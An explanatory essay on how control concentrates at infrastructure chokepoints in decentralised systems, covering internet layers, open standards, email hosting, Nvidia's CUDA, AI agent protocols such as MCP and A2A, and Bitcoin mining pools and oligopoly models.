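# How control concentrates at infrastructure chokepoints in decentralised systems, from the internet to AI compute

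## What decentralisation spreads out and what a chokepoint is

In a decentralised system, many independent parties run the components, and the whole can work without any single one of them. Examples include the internet, email and public blockchains such as Bitcoin. Such systems still often come to depend on a few companies for hardware, electricity, data centres or access to users. When that dependence is strong enough, it creates a chokepoint, which is a part of the system that many depend on, few control, and users cannot easily replace or bypass. Engineers and scholars have studied this pattern longest on the internet, but the same questions have more recently arisen over the chips and data centres behind artificial intelligence (AI).

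### The layers between a reader and a website

When someone opens a small independent website, the request passes through a series of technical layers, each of which relies on the ones below it. Different companies usually run these layers. In August 2017 Cloudflare, which relays and shields other people's websites, cut off the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, listed more than a dozen kinds of organisation that help bring content to readers, and wrote that any of them could regulate that content.

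The request starts on a device, whose maker decides what software it will run, and in a browser, whose maker decides which pages to flag or block. It then travels over an access network run by an internet service provider (ISP), which can block particular addresses. The browser gets the site's numerical address from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. That lookup depends on several firms: the one that answers the reader's query, the one that publishes the site's address, the registrar that sold the name, and the registry that runs the name's ending, such as .com. Any of them can stop the name from working while the site keeps running.

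The next layer is the certificate, a small signed file in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain name. The authority can revoke the certificate, and the digital-rights group EFF points out that a browser may then refuse to load the page and give the reader no way past the warning. A host stores the pages and can close the owner's account. Transit networks connect the host to everyone else, and a content delivery network (CDN) such as Cloudflare's often sits between the host and readers, keeping copies near readers and absorbing attacks. All of these services depend on electricity. A utility can stop every site in a data centre by refusing to supply it, but cannot single one out.

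Refusals of service tend to be less precise the further a company is from the content. EFF describes how the US Chamber of Commerce, trying to silence a parody site by the activist group the Yes Men, sent a copyright notice to Hurricane Electric, the network upstream of the site's host. The host resisted, so Hurricane Electric shut down its whole connection, temporarily taking hundreds of unrelated sites offline. An upstream firm also has little reason to fight such demands, since defending a lawsuit often costs more than any one customer pays it.

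Spain has a larger, ongoing case. In December 2024, the football league LaLiga and Telefónica Audiovisual Digital obtained a court order requiring Spanish ISPs to block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The blocklists regularly include Cloudflare addresses that many unrelated sites share, according to *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* (Van der Sar). A study by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found that the blocks had taken down more than 500,000 legitimate sites, including those of Amnesty and Greenpeace (Stan, 2026, *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites*). By late October 2026, Olivier Maras, a consultant in Pego, had gone 115 hours without access to the business (Bustos, 2026, *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*). The security association RootedCON had announced a challenge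 in May 2025, but the Constitutional Court declined to hear it, ruling that it lacked special constitutional significance (Van der Sar).

The order binds the ISPs, but it also harms bystanders because a company at another layer has put many sites behind the same addresses.

### What Baran measured

One of the earliest accounts in computer networking of what decentralisation spreads out is narrower than later uses of the word suggest. In *On Distributed Communications*, written for the research organisation RAND, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred major communications stations might keep communicating after an enemy attack. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, forming a star. Baran also drew a hierarchy of stars joined into a larger star, with an extra link forming a loop. People sometimes called this kind of network "decentralized", Baran wrote, "because complete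 reliance upon a single point is not always required".

Baran did not think "not always" was a strong enough condition, because destroying a few nodes could still bring down a decentralised network. He favoured a third design, the distributed network. This is a mesh in which each station has links to several neighbours and messages take whatever path survives.

To test it, Baran simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, varying the number of links and the chance that each station was destroyed. He measured the share of stations that survived and could still reach the largest surviving group, so small cut-off groups counted as lost. With roughly three times the minimum number of links needed to connect every station, even very heavy attacks cut off almost no stations beyond those they destroyed, up to a sharp threshold where the network quickly broke up. Adding more links helped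 little.

Baran's measure does not account for ownership. One company could own all 324 stations and the score would not change. That is reasonable for a designer worried about bombs, but it means a network can score very well and still let a single party refuse service to anyone on it.

### Failure and refusal

Engineers therefore need to separate two meanings of the everyday word "centralised". In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, the engineer Mark Nottingham uses "technical centralization" for Baran's problem, a machine or link whose failure stops the system. Engineers understand this problem well and usually solve it by adding spare components. Nottingham uses "centralization" on its own for a state in which one entity, or a small group, can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" an internet function.

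A system can spread out its machines without spreading out control, or the reverse. A large cloud operator, a company that runs data centres and rents out their computing power, keeps spare machines in many places, so the failure of one does not stop the service. But the company controls all of them and can close an account everywhere at once. A hobbyist's website that runs on a single computer at home goes down if the disk fails, but no hosting company can remove it.

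The word "exclusively" is important to the definition. Nottingham notes that there are many cloud providers and, in most places, several mobile networks, which weakens the case for calling either function centralised. Whether control is exclusive depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers or use two at once. The definition comes from RFC 9518, which Nottingham contributed independently. Although the document appears in the series that carries the internet's technical standards, it is not a standard, and it gives Nottingham's views rather than the consensus of the standards community.

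Something is a chokepoint only if others depend on it, few parties control it and it lacks substitutes. The consultant's web host is usually not one, because many firms sell hosting and a site can move, though moving takes time and effort. The root of the DNS, the list at the top from which every lookup can begin, is a chokepoint. The DNS needs a single root because a name has to lead to the same place wherever someone types it. Nottingham counts this as centralisation that users need. ICANN, a body with representatives from governments, operators and users, oversees the root to limit the risk. A chokepoint can therefore exist even when nobody has done wrong and no better design was available.

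Whether a service has substitutes can change over time and differ between users. EFF says the same of which services count as infrastructure, and adds that the answer may depend on the resources of the person whom a company cuts off. Cloudflare had long argued that dropping a customer left the content online, only slower and easier to attack. By 2017 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, thought this argument was becoming less valid, because attacks had grown so large that a site that upset anyone would go offline without a network like Cloudflare's in front of it. Cloudflare sells that protection, so his claim calls for some caution. But the hackers who first demanded that Cloudflare drop the Daily Stormer evidently agreed with him, since they wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could attack the site.

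### How the internet community writes standards

Separately owned layers can work together because they follow open standards, which are published specifications that anyone may implement. Many of the internet's core standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It uses bottom-up standard-setting, in which volunteers write the standards and adoption depends on the market rather than the law. Anyone may contribute online or at meetings, and participants represent themselves, not their employers. The IETF has no formal membership, a principle restated in a July 2026 draft of its working-group rules. Alvestrand (2004) states in *A Mission Statement for the IETF* that a standard tells people how to do something if they choose to do it. The IETF does not mandate or police the use of its standards.

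IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by majority vote. The chair has to establish that the group has properly considered each objection, but the group need not act on it. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes an engineer who calls protocol X a hack and wants the more elegant protocol Y. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a great deal of code like X and do not want to risk something untested. If the chair judges that they have weighed the objection, the work goes ahead even if the engineer still objects. A hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if nobody has answered the five. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion without a count.

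Resnick wrote partly to complain that practice had drifted towards voting. The matter is still under discussion, and *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, a draft of August 2026 (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), would amend the formal rules. The IETF's process also has a centre, a steering group of senior participants that approves each standard. Still, the process makes it hard for any one company to dictate a specification. It does not control who then builds the equipment, runs the service or wins the customers.

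### Control after decentralisation

Alvestrand's statement lists decentralised control among the ideas the IETF community embraces, and describes it as a choice more than a technical fact. Many people outside the IETF took it as a fact and concluded that nobody could control a network with no centre. The media theorist Alexander Galloway argued against that belief in *Protocol* (2004), which contrasts two parts of the internet. TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that moves data, lets any computer address any other as an equal, whereas the DNS is organised as an upside-down tree. To find www.rhizome.org, a lookup starts at the root, which points to the machine in charge of "org", which points to the one in charge of "rhizome", which supplies the address. Nearly all web traffic has to go through this hierarchy to reach the network of equals, and whoever controls a branch controls everything below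 it.

Deleting China's domain ending from the root would break the names that use it, but the machines would keep their numerical addresses, and Chinese sites with .com names would still resolve. Galloway therefore overstates the root's power when he suggests that a change there could make China vanish from the internet within a day. The root is a chokepoint over names, and much less of one over connections. Galloway also argues more broadly that shared protocols are themselves a form of control, because computers that do not follow them cannot connect. This is true, but it is a different kind of control. A registry can refuse one customer, whereas a protocol applies to everyone alike and gives nobody the power to refuse.

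Internet governance scholars focused on the power to refuse. In *Governance by Infrastructure*, DeNardis and Musiani (2016) describe a shift from governance of infrastructure to governance by infrastructure. The first means keeping the internet stable, such as by deciding who gets which name or address. In the second, governments and companies use the same names, addresses and protocols for purposes unrelated to running a network, such as law enforcement or censorship. Spain's matchday blocks, for example, use the addressing system to protect broadcasting rights.

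*The myth of the decentralised internet* (Mathew, 2016) traces how separate networks have found routes to one another, which they now do through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). On the ARPANET, the US research network that began with four sites in 1969, each gateway computer chose its own routes, but one contractor, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, monitored and managed all the gateways. The ARPANET's successor from 1985, the NSFNET, had three tiers, with a single backbone at the top. Its first routing protocol worked only if the networks formed a tree, with no loops.

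BGP, which dates from 1989, removed that restriction by having each network add its own number to every route announcement it passes on and ignore any announcement that already contains that number. In principle, networks could now connect in any pattern without a central point. But BGP could not check whether an announcement was true, so the NSFNET's operators filtered announcements against a central database.

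When the NSFNET was privatised in 1995, a new central database was meant to take over this job. Its managers could not compel anyone to use it. Some providers withheld their entries to keep rivals from seeing who their customers were, and the records became incomplete and unreliable. Since then, stable routing has depended largely on a few tens of well-connected networks, out of more than 55,000 when Mathew wrote, and on personal trust between their engineers.

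Mathew concludes that the internet has never been decentralised and never can be, and prefers to call it "distributed". The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because the internet Mathew describes, with several centres of power at different scales, looks much like the hierarchy of stars that Baran labelled "decentralized". If decentralisation means only that many independent parties run a system's parts and none is indispensable to the whole, the internet has been decentralised since 1995. But its history shows that a system can meet that definition and still have centres of power.

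### Two claims that writers often merge

That finding supports the claim that decentralisation fails to prevent concentration. Nottingham makes a version of this claim, arguing that decentralised standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient, because the causes often lie outside technology. Evidence for this is fairly easy to find, since any system with an open design and an important layer held by a few firms is an example.

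A stronger claim is that decentralisation causes concentration. Supporting it requires a mechanism by which the open design itself leads a few operators to control a function, and some reason to think that a centrally run system would have been less concentrated. Nottingham partly supports the claim, observing that efforts to decentralise often move centralisation elsewhere, for example into governance or deployment. The failed routing database seems to be an example, because no central operator could insist on accurate records and everyone came to rely on the largest networks. But a single backbone controlled routing between the regions before 1995, whereas a few tens of networks shared the central positions afterwards, so control was spread among more networks than before, although nobody had appointed them.

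## How open standards leave control to the layers they do not cover

An open standard fixes how two parts of a system connect, so any firm can make either part, buyers can switch suppliers, and suppliers have to compete on price. But customers still pay for the whole system, so if a neighbouring part remains scarce, its supplier can keep more of that money and set terms for everyone who needs the part. A standard can therefore spread out control at the layer it covers while concentrating it at the adjacent layer.

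### Where the profit moves

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, gave the best-known account of this shift in a March 2004 talk to a conference of open-source software businesses, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014). He began by arguing that when a product is not yet good enough for its customers, engineers get the most out of it by designing all its parts together, because a fixed interface between parts limits what they can try. Firms that make the whole product therefore win, and their suppliers earn little. In the early years of computing, by Christensen's figures, IBM had 70% of the market and 95% of the profit.

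Eventually the product becomes better than most customers need, and they start to care more about quickly getting exactly the version they want. Manufacturers respond with modular designs, whose parts fit together through standard interfaces. Christensen gave the example of an engineer at Compaq whose boss wants a better computer than Dell's. The engineer can choose a faster processor or a larger disk, but Dell can buy the same ones from the same suppliers. Profit therefore moved from assembly to the processor and the operating system, which still limited what a computer could do. When IBM entered the personal computer business, it kept the assembly and left the processor to Intel and the operating system to Microsoft.

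Christensen called the general pattern the "law of conservation of modularity". Where two layers meet, one has to be adaptable so that engineers can optimise the other. Google could adapt Linux to suit its search engine, whereas people who write programs for Windows must work around an operating system they cannot change. Christensen concluded that when one layer becomes a commodity, the next layer stops being one.

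The rule gives only a rough idea of where the money will go. Christensen thought Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, created its value in the software that keeps the operating system from crashing. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, whose ideas Christensen was drawing on, replied from the audience that Red Hat's real skill was assembling the open-source pieces.

### Bottlenecks, and two forecasts that failed

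Management researchers call the scarce part a bottleneck. According to Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016), in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, a component becomes a bottleneck when its performance, quality or availability falls behind that of the parts it works with. Bottlenecks can also be non-technical. In the US home solar industry, for example, a shortage of affordable finance for customers held back early growth. Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, argues that firms both create and capture value at bottlenecks. But a bottleneck is not necessarily a chokepoint, because if many firms can supply the missing part, the shortage ends and nobody gains lasting power from it.

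Some firms open a system in order to control its bottleneck. Baldwin's *When Open Architecture Beats Closed* describes how a firm with little money can do this. The firm identifies the bottleneck, redesigns the system so that the bottleneck sits inside one module, and lets anyone connect to that module at a few key interfaces. Other companies then supply the rest of the system, while the firm spends its own money on making the best version of the module they all need.

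Christensen expected carmakers to repeat IBM's mistake and lose profits to the companies that made their parts. General Motors and Ford had sold off their parts operations as Delphi and Visteon. By 2004 the supplier Dana was selling complete rolling chassis instead of axles, so Dana, not Ford, determined how a car felt to ride in.

*Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015), a study of the car industry from 1997 to 2007, found that carmakers kept control of the industry. Many of them had taken the personal computer as their model and embraced both modular design and outsourcing. By the mid-2000s they had dropped the modular designs but were still outsourcing. The evidence included interviews with carmakers and suppliers, which researchers in seven countries carried out mostly while the changes were happening.

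Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons. Each carmaker's modules followed its own closed standards, unlike the parts of a personal computer, which fit any maker's machine. Carmakers also remained responsible for making the parts work together, answered to regulators and courts for the finished car, and controlled the customer's experience of it. Because cars change slowly, carmakers had time to reverse course.

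Christensen's forecast for phones did no better. In May 2012, in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, he worried that modular phones running Android would push the iPhone aside, as modular computers had made Apple a minor player. Android spread to far more phones, but Apple kept designing the iPhone's hardware and software together and made very large profits from it. A defender could answer that phones in 2012 were not yet good enough for customers to stop paying for improvement, but it is a weakness in the theory that this point is hard to identify in advance.

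Profit therefore moves as Christensen described only if the interface is open to the whole industry, the firm that assembles the product has no other hold on its customers, and the neighbouring part is hard to copy.

### Email and the cost of filtering

The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) lets any mail server send a message to any other. The owner of a domain publishes an MX record, a DNS entry that names the server accepting its mail. The sender's server looks up that record and delivers the message there. Engineers call this design federation, which means that independently run servers exchange data through a shared standard and no central operator has to approve a new server.

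Anyone can run an email server, including spammers. SMTP covers delivery and leaves each operator to decide which messages to accept. Nottingham writes that running a server became much more onerous as the defences against spam grew more complex, which gave owners a growing reason to hand the job to a specialist. Domain owners once commonly ran their own servers, but most have since paid someone else to do it, according to APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023). Many also pay for a separate filtering service that inspects messages before they reach the company that stores them.

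Filtering also gives large providers power over small ones, because each provider applies its own rules. If a large provider rejects a small server's messages as unwanted, the small server's users can no longer reach many of their correspondents, and its operator has little recourse. Rejecting the large provider's mail would barely affect the large provider.

Google and Microsoft handle email for far more popular domains than any other named provider. Berezin found in 2026 that Google received mail for 21.8% of the top-million domains that publish MX records, and Microsoft for 16.8%. The next named provider, the filtering company Proofpoint, had 1.9%. The share of domains running their own servers had fallen to 22.4%, according to the Internet Society's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*.

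Google and Microsoft's combined share, 38.6%, is well above the share of about 24% reported in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020). The two studies used different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but its direction is clearer. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Patringenaru reports that computer scientists at the University of California San Diego followed hundreds of thousands of domains from 2017 to 2021 and found that the two companies' share was growing. China and Russia were the exceptions to their dominance.

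Measures of concentration in email hosting depend heavily on which domains researchers count. Across 30.3 million domains of all sizes, DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) puts Google's share at 11.97% and Microsoft's at 9.60%. GoDaddy, which resells Microsoft's service, has another 4.5%, bringing the combined share to about 26%. National figures can be much higher. Seijsener's *From Diversity to Dominance* (2025) covers five European country-code domains and reports that the five largest hosts, whichever companies they were, handled up to 70.1% of email hosting under one of them.

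All these figures probably understate the role of the largest providers. They count gmail.com as one domain despite its enormous number of mailboxes. And when a filtering company screens mail before passing it to Google or Microsoft, the MX record usually shows only the filtering company.

Whether email has a chokepoint depends on what a user needs from it. A company that dislikes Microsoft's service can change its MX record, move its old messages to another host and keep its addresses. But only Google's servers accept mail for Gmail users, so a small mail provider whose messages Google rejects has no other way to deliver them.

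Email also suggests how decentralisation can lead to concentration. Anyone could send mail, so spam grew, and because filtering it took substantial resources, people moved to large providers. This history shows that an open design can become more concentrated over time, but not that openness leaves control in fewer hands than a closed design would. A mail service with a single owner would have been completely concentrated from the start.

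### Ways to keep control while using a standard

Unlike email providers, which at least accept mail from one another, operators of chat services have often refused to connect at all. The Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP) is a chat standard that lets users of different services talk to each other. Some operators allow this, but Nottingham notes that many of the largest use XMPP only within their own service, so their users cannot reach anyone outside it.

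The IETF's standards are voluntary, so it cannot object if a large operator chooses not to connect with other services. A large operator also has less to gain from connecting than a small one, since most of the people its users want to reach may already be on the service. Similarly, commercial social networks did not use Activity Streams, a standard format for social media posts and activity, to connect with one another, although it had been available for some time.

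A firm can also adopt a standard and add features that other firms' products lack. If customers come to rely on these features, following the published standard is no longer enough to compete. Nottingham gives the example of SOAP, a format for messages between programs. It was so flexible, and did so little on its own, that vendors could require their own extensions, which favoured those with the most market power. A more complete standard reduces this risk but may be so expensive to implement that few firms try, as is the case with web browsers.

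Large firms also have an advantage while a standard is being written. Anyone may take part in the IETF, but doing so effectively takes time, money and expertise, and Nottingham acknowledges that these requirements favour larger companies. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that big firms often employ specialists who work only on standards. These specialists can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own.

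Ten Oever's *Human Rights Are Not a Bug* is harsher, describing internet governance bodies as essentially places where industry regulates itself. Rough consensus protects a small group that attends with a good objection, but it does nothing for people who cannot afford to send anyone. Ten Oever points to the large number of participants with corporate ties. This shows who takes part, but it does not show that rival companies want the same thing or usually get it.

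One firm's product can become the standard because everyone uses it, without a committee writing one. Mueller and Yoo cite CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running calculations on its graphics processors (GPUs). AI developers use CUDA to train and run models, and Mueller and Yoo write that it was at one point virtually indispensable for advanced AI work. Programmers anywhere can write for CUDA, but Nvidia decides how it changes and which chips it supports. A rival with an equally fast chip must also persuade programmers to rewrite or translate their code. This resembles the strategy Baldwin describes, in which many people can use an interface but one firm supplies a scarce component.

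Mueller and Yoo add that doubts arose in January 2025 about whether CUDA was still indispensable, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had bypassed it for some functions. But DeepSeek did so with PTX, a lower-level programming language that also belongs to Nvidia, and it still depended on Nvidia's chips.

### Standards for AI agents

AI companies are adopting open standards for agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses other software to carry it out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent finds and uses outside tools and data. Without a common protocol, developers need a separate adapter for each pairing of model and tool, so 10 models and 100 tools would require 1,000 adapters. With MCP, each model and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

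The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Google released it in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. An agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do. Another agent can then send it a task, follow its progress and collect the result without seeing the first agent's plans, prompts or tools.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, is central to this work. Its purpose is to keep agents from splitting into incompatible systems, each belonging to one vendor, according to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews these protocols and the systems built around them, relying mainly on public documents and earlier research. All but one of the researchers work at Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in agents.

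They consider the foundation important because it brings the protocols under neutral governance early, with lasting processes for managing versions, changes and conformance. The protocols around it include MCP, A2A and AGENTS.md, a file of local instructions for agents working on a software project. The foundation has also reduced duplication by merging ACP, an earlier protocol for communication between agents, into the work on A2A.

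Governing the protocols leaves much undecided. MCP specifies how an agent calls a tool, but Xiong and colleagues stress that it cannot guarantee that the call is safe or authorised. Community-run MCP servers vary in quality and have inconsistent permission systems. A2A has no settled way to check Agent Cards at scale, so an agent may struggle to confirm that another agent matches its card. Separate projects, AGNTCY and SLIM, are working on discovery, routing and secure messaging.

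Registries, where agents find new abilities, already have a problem that resembles spam. ClawHub, a registry for users of the agent software OpenClaw, lets anyone in its community publish a "skill" that an agent can install. Ruan counts more than 10,700 published skills and reports an attack involving 1,184 malicious ones. Ruan also checked the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 governance functions derived from a sociological theory and found at most 19% of them present. The exact figure should not carry much weight because it depends on Ruan's choice of functions. But if checking skills and agents takes as many resources as filtering mail, users will have a similar reason to rely on a few large firms, which could then decide which agents get through.

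MCP and A2A also do not specify who supplies the models or the computing power (compute) that runs them. MCP may weaken a model supplier's hold on its customers by making it easier to connect a different model to the same tools, provided that other suppliers offer a comparable model. It also makes the tools easier to replace, so Christensen's rule does not settle which side will profit. That depends on what remains scarce, which could be the strongest models or the accelerators they run on. It could also be the application that hosts the agent, because MCP leaves it with the authority to approve or refuse requests from outside servers.

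### The case for voluntary AI standards

Mueller and Yoo want standards to do more than connect products. They argue that open, voluntary bodies should write most of the detailed rules for AI, including tests for security and bias, formats for disclosing how developers built a model, and procedures for reporting flaws. They claim this approach compares well with the realistic alternative, detailed government regulation, though they do not present it as ideal.

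Part of their argument is that competing standards allow experimentation. Users can choose the standard that works best, and the winner is hard to predict. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers, frustrated by the IETF's slow pace, formed the World Wide Web Consortium.

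A government that imposes a bad specification, by contrast, forces everyone to keep using it until officials change it. Mueller and Yoo point to the Clipper Chip, a US government scheme that would have given law enforcement access to encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious security flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

They also argue that private firms know more about AI than regulators do and can update rules faster. Governments struggle to hire AI experts when companies pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. Voluntary standards can also apply across borders more easily than national laws.

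Firms can ignore a voluntary standard. Mueller and Yoo accept that this is a real problem where compliance costs money and brings no immediate benefit, as with standards against bias, but they argue that the threat of regulation gives firms a reason to act before governments do. Existing law also applies to AI, so a company that uses it to screen job applicants must obey employment discrimination law, and a developer whose careless work injures someone may have to pay damages. Courts can treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care. Companies that move to a more lenient standards body also risk a public backlash if another body has written stricter rules with wider participation.

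Mueller and Yoo concede that large companies have more knowledge and money than other participants in standard-setting, and may write standards that raise rivals' costs. But the same companies also influence governments. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did.

They add that in AI, chip makers, cloud operators, model developers and application developers have competing interests, which makes it harder for any one group to dominate. Standards bodies can also require agreement within each group of participants and provide support for those with fewer resources. ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, has kept working under an elaborate arrangement of this kind, despite frequent complaints that registries and registrars have too much influence.

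### Layers without a standard

These replies are strongest when several companies need a common standard and have to negotiate it. Much of the control described above arises without such negotiation. Nvidia can change CUDA without the agreement of cloud operators or model developers, so their competing interests cannot restrain it as they might in a committee. A chat operator can also refuse to federate by not using the standard, without needing to capture a standards body.

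The replies about enforcement have a similar gap. Discrimination and negligence law deal with harm from how companies build or use AI, and generally do not oblige a chip maker to supply a customer. Public backlash depends on people being able to point to a better standard that a company has rejected. Competition law and the threat of regulation could reach a dominant supplier, but that pressure comes from the state and does not depend on a standard.

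This limits what Mueller and Yoo's proposal can do about concentration, but it doesn't refute them. They are mainly concerned with making AI safe and trustworthy, and they leave anticompetitive conduct in standard-setting to the government. Engineers could write an open standard for programming AI chips, and it would help customers switch if several firms made good chips, but producing more chips would still require more factories.

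Nottingham similarly concludes that the internet's standards, including IP, TCP, HTTP and the DNS, allow companies to build centralised services on top of them, and that the IETF could not stop such services by refusing to approve a protocol. In *RFC 9518* (Nottingham, 2023), a post announcing the RFC, Nottingham recalls starting work on it in the hope that standards could make a difference, but becoming less optimistic after looking more closely at the markets and the companies' incentives.

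Email and XMPP are good evidence for RFC 9518's conclusion that open standards are not sufficient to avoid centralisation. It is harder to show that open standards are necessary, and Nottingham writes only that they "may be". The car industry still has many competing manufacturers, even though their modules followed closed standards. The case for necessity is stronger for services whose users need to reach one another. More than a fifth of popular domains still run their own mail servers, and their users can exchange messages with Gmail users because both use SMTP. Someone who leaves a chat service that refuses to federate can no longer use chat to reach the people who stay.

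## Why few firms end up supplying the infrastructure

An open standard lets anyone enter a market, but how many firms survive there depends largely on what the service costs to supply, how much risk each supplier can bear and how customers choose between suppliers. Blockchains are a useful test case because their designers tried to avoid having a centre, and their public records usually show who produced each block of transactions.

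### Costs that fall with size

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays however much it sells. Suppose a service costs a fixed $100 million to build and $1 per customer to run. A firm with one million customers has to charge each of them $101 to break even, whereas a firm with 100 million can charge $2. The smaller firm could therefore fail even if it is just as well managed.

In older industries, firms eventually struggled to find enough workers or capital to keep growing. APNIC's *An economic perspective on Internet centrality* (2023) argues that digital services have largely escaped these limits because serving one more customer costs very little. A larger service may also be better. Google can improve its search results with data from billions of users, and in 2011 its scientist Peter Norvig said the company had more data than its rivals but not better algorithms.

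Investors also encourage concentration. According to APNIC, venture capital funds often prefer to back one company that could become a monopoly, because a monopoly can charge far more than its costs.

Switching costs, meaning the money, time and functionality a customer loses by moving to another supplier, help a large firm stay large. Once Microsoft Office dominated office software, people knew how to use it and needed to open each other's files. Even at the same price, a rival had to be better by enough to justify retraining staff and converting documents.

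### Pooling risk

Bitcoin shows how risk can push small operators to join together. Its miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger by running machines that guess the answer to a puzzle. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of all the guesses. The winner receives 3.125 bitcoins plus transaction fees. The protocol adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are running.

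A miner with a millionth of the Bitcoin network's computing power, which in late 2026 takes a handful of modern machines, would find one block every 19 years on average. At the price of $85,930 per bitcoin listed in early October 2026 on Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, that block would pay about $269,000, or an average of $39 a day over the 19 years. But the miner has roughly a three-in-four chance of earning nothing in the first five years, while still paying for electricity every month.

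Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their guesses and divides the rewards. In a pay-per-share pool, the operator takes over the risk by paying a fixed amount for each unit of work, whether or not the pool finds a block. *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) models how miners might weigh profit against risk when choosing between such pools. Miners who work alone had found only 41 blocks in 2026 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026), or roughly one in every 1,200 blocks.

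Large pools have steadier incomes. A pool with 25% of the computing power expects to find 36 of the day's 144 blocks, and on about seven days in ten it finds between 31 and 41. A pool with 1% finds none on almost one day in four, so it needs larger reserves relative to its income. But the benefit of extra size soon shrinks, because a pool with 5% already finds at least one block practically every day. The need for steady daily income therefore explains why pools exist and why tiny ones struggle, but it is a weaker explanation for why two pools produce nearly half of all blocks.

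Game theorists have proposed a stronger incentive to combine. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) describes a model called an "Oceanic Game", which has a few large pools and many tiny miners (the "ocean"). In this model, miners have a lasting incentive to merge into pools.

### Joining what is already large

In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published a simple model of how some members of networks such as the web end up with far more links than others. New members arrive one at a time, and each links to a few existing members. A member's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of links it already has. Barabási and Albert called this rule preferential attachment.

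Under this rule, a member's expected number of links grows with the square root of the network's size. The 100th member to join will, on average, have ten times as many links as the 10,000th, even though it is no better.

People often have good reasons to choose what others already use. A fax machine was of little use to its first owners and became more useful as other offices bought one. Economists call this a network effect, and it gives people choosing a social network or messaging service a reason to join the largest.

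But preferential attachment alone does not create a monopoly. In Barabási and Albert's model, the largest member's share of all links shrinks as the network grows. One member ends up with most of the links only if members attract new links more than in proportion to the links they already have. The model therefore explains why a few suppliers become much larger than the rest, but not why the rest disappear.

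### A contest for a fixed reward

Arnosti and Weinberg's *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2018) offers an explanation based on costs. In their model, each operator buys capacity at a constant unit cost, and operators share a fixed reward in proportion to their capacity. Bitcoin roughly fits the model because extra machines do not make blocks appear faster.

If all operators have the same costs, they buy the same amount of capacity and split the reward equally. An operator has a reason to stop growing, since each new machine reduces what its existing machines earn. Let Q be the total capacity and set the total reward at 1, so that each unit of capacity earns 1/Q. An operator with share s gains only (1 − s)/Q from one more unit, because part of what that unit earns comes from its existing machines. It stops buying when that gain equals its cost per unit, c, so its share is 1 − cQ.

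Arnosti and Weinberg write c* for 1/Q, so the share becomes 1 − c/c*. The shares of the n active operators must add up to 1, so c* equals the sum of their costs divided by n − 1. An operator whose cost is at or above c* stays out, because a unit of capacity would earn it no more than the unit costs. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that only one outcome satisfies these conditions.

Suppose five operators have costs between 1.00 and 1.20. Their costs add up to 5.50, and dividing by 4 gives a c* of 1.375. If operator A then cuts its cost to 0.80, c* falls to 1.325.

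| Operator | Unit cost | Share | Share after A cuts its cost to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| B | 1.05 | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| C | 1.10 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| D | 1.15 | 16.4% | 13.2% |
| E | 1.20 | 12.7% | 9.4% |

A 20% cut in A's cost raises its share by almost half. Its profit more than doubles, from 7% of the reward to 16%, because in this model an operator's profit, as a fraction of the reward, is the square of its share. (The squares of all the shares add up to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration.) The cut also keeps out newcomers, such as an operator with a cost of 1.35, which could have entered before.

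No operator in the example leaves, and A would have to cut its cost to 0.30 to drive out E. With more operators, small cost differences can exclude many of them. An operator stays out if the percentages by which its rivals undercut it add up to 100 or more. Three rivals with costs 20% lower and five with costs 10% lower are together enough to keep it out. In another of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, every operator's cost is at most twice the lowest, but only seven take part, however many operators there are, and the two cheapest hold more than two-thirds of the capacity.

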